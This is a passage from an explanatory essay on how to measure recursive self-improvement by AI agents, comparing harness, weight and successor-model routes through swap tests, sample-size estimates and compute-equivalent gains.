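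Hu and colleagues' figures for human-built harnesses partly support Brown. On SWE-bench Verified, the OpenHands harness beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. The newer model had less room to improve, but that doesn't explain the whole drop, because OpenHands removed about 29 percent of the older model's failures and only 16 percent of the newer one's. On SWE-bench Pro, the OpenCode harness's lead fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with Qwen3.7-Max.

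On ProgramBench, by contrast, only the newest Qwen and DeepSeek models consistently benefited from OpenCode, gaining 8.8 and 7.3 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models on bug fixing, which would make a harness less necessary for that work. On longer and less familiar tasks, a model may have to be fairly strong before it can use a complicated harness well.

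Evolved harnesses can also be a poor fit for other models. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes a system that evolves harnesses for security work. A harness built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points. The same harness raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points, but a harness built for Gemma raised it by 32.2. The final AIDE² harness also had mixed results with other models. These comparisons mostly use different models from roughly the same period, so they don't show whether a harness keeps its lead across several generations of one model family.

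*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested five harnesses on small models and found that the benefit of a good harness rose or fell with model size depending on how it was calculated. One estimate was consistent with either a rise or a fall. A convincing test of this trend would leave out harnesses that barely work, use tasks hard enough that the best model doesn't get a near-perfect score, and include either a single model family or at least two families at every size.

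### Letting the improved agent take over

None of these tests shows whether an agent has become better at improving agents. Testing that requires comparing an earlier and a later improver with the same starting point and budget. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this a swap test.

A single run can't show whether the improver is getting better, however steadily its scores rise. If any improver would gain 0.1 from system A and 0.8 from system B, because B has some obvious faults, then a late improver working on B will look far better than an early one working on A, although the two are equally good. Gains can also shrink near the top of a scale even while the improver gets better. More data from the same kind of run doesn't solve the problem if each improver only works on its own system.

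The swap test could distinguish the routes by pairing the old and new harnesses with the old and new weights and testing each of the four combinations as an improver. If the harness route works, the old model should be a better improver in the new harness than in the old one. If the weights route works, a model that has edited its own weights should be a better improver than the old model when both use the old harness. The successor route could be tested in the same way as the weights route, with a newly trained model in place of the self-edited one.

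There is some evidence for each effect. The evolved improvers in *Hyperagents* did better even though their models were frozen, so a harness can make an improver better. The improver's weights also matter, since *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 mini gained more from harnesses written by stronger models than from its own. This conflicts somewhat with the comparison AlphaSignal cites, in which models of different strength wrote about equally useful updates.

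The kind of harness work may explain the difference. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), each model had to work out what had gone wrong in 60 runs from five fields, and the stronger model of each family gained more. GPT-5.6 Luna made its agent 9.2 points worse, mainly by deleting too much of the history. The agent then took longer because it lacked information it needed, and Luna misdiagnosed this as pointless repetition and deleted even more.

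Swap tests need many runs, because luck affects every round of a search. A standard rule gives the number of runs for each improver as roughly

*n* = 16 × (*s*/*d*)²

where *s* is the standard deviation of the final results between runs and *d* is the difference to detect. This gives about an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. MetaRSI's updated improver gained 2.3 points more than the original. If results typically varied by 2 points between runs, detecting such a difference would take about 12 runs of each improver, and a difference half as large would take about 48. AIDE² had three runs of each, which can reliably detect only a difference of more than twice the standard deviation.

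In Chen, Zhu and Zheng's audit, 90 studies call their own systems recursive self-improvement, but only 20 of them ran the full loop at least twice and tested the results independently. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) set its criteria for a better improver in advance. Its simulated robot agent improved across tasks, but repeated runs did not show a clear advantage from its one change to the improver.

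One successful swap test would show a single recursive step. To show that improvement compounds, researchers would have to repeat the test with later improvers and find that the advantage grows with each new one.

### Measuring a laboratory's progress in one unit

Inside an AI company, harnesses, training methods and computing power improve together, so the company needs a common unit to compare their contributions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance as much as a given change does. If a harness raises a score from 50 to 60 percent, and reaching 60 by training alone would take five times the compute, the harness has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

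Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed, including tools, prompts and harnesses, helped as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning a model to use such a technique typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The estimates are rough because the team ran no experiments of its own, and the models they cover are now very old.

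Gains in this unit multiply. Suppose a company's agents improve in a year as much as they would from a 60-fold increase in computing power, with a factor of 4 from actual growth in computing power, 3 from better training methods and 5 from better harnesses. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add, harnesses account for 39 percent of the progress, computing power for 34 percent and training methods for 27 percent.

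*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an estimate of this kind for the whole field. More computing power and better pretraining together produced a gain of more than 10 times a year, and improvements made after pretraining raised the total to more than 30 times. The later improvements therefore contributed a factor of about 3, or roughly a third of the progress on a logarithmic scale. They include fine-tuning as well as harnesses, so harnesses alone contributed less.

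One weakness of the unit is that the same change can be worth more at one scale than at another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain as a function *f*(*C*) of the training compute *C*. A new method needs only *C*/*f*(*C*) to match what the old method achieves with *C*, so a single multiplier holds only for a stated value of *C*. Harness gains probably need to be stated for a particular model as well, since OpenHands helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet much more than Claude 4 Sonnet. Some harness gains have no equivalent in training, because no amount of training would let a model without internet access read today's news.

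Compute-equivalent gain also measures how much a change helped but not who made it. To find out how much progress came from people, a company would have to record who proposed, carried out and checked each improvement. It could also assign some research tasks at random to people working with older agents, or with none. If the successor route is under way, training improvements that agents found should account for a growing share of progress, and the human share of the work should keep falling. If harness changes are driving the process, research should speed up when the company improves the harness, even before it has a new model. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the data needed to check these predictions.

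### What different results would favour

| Observation | Route it would favour |
|---|---|
| Coverage keeps rising as an agent with a frozen model writes its own tools | Harness |
| Coverage is the same with every harness | Weights or successor |
| An evolved harness keeps its lead over several generations of models | Harness |
| The lead disappears, and a new search finds little to add | Weights or successor |
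| A new harness makes the same model a better improver | Harness |
| A model becomes a better improver in the same harness after editing its own weights | Weights |
| Agents find most of the training improvements, and each new model finds them faster with less human help | Successor |
| New harnesses and new weights are each worth much more together than alone | A loop that alternates between them |

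These results would mostly show how much each route can contribute, not which comes first. In the invented example, an agent that changes its harness first goes from 40 to 52, and new weights then take it to 68, so the harness appears to add 12 points and the weights 16. If the agent changes its weights first, they appear to add 10 points and the harness 18. The gain measured for the second change includes the interaction between the two, so whichever part changes first looks less important.

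To find out whether scaffolding or weight changes came first, researchers need dated versions of the agent and a swap test on each, to identify the earliest change that made the agent better at self-improvement. That change might be small and add little to the final result. Measuring which kind of change contributed most requires testing combinations that may never have existed in the agent's history, such as the newest model in the oldest harness. A company can run those tests only if it has kept both the models and the harnesses.
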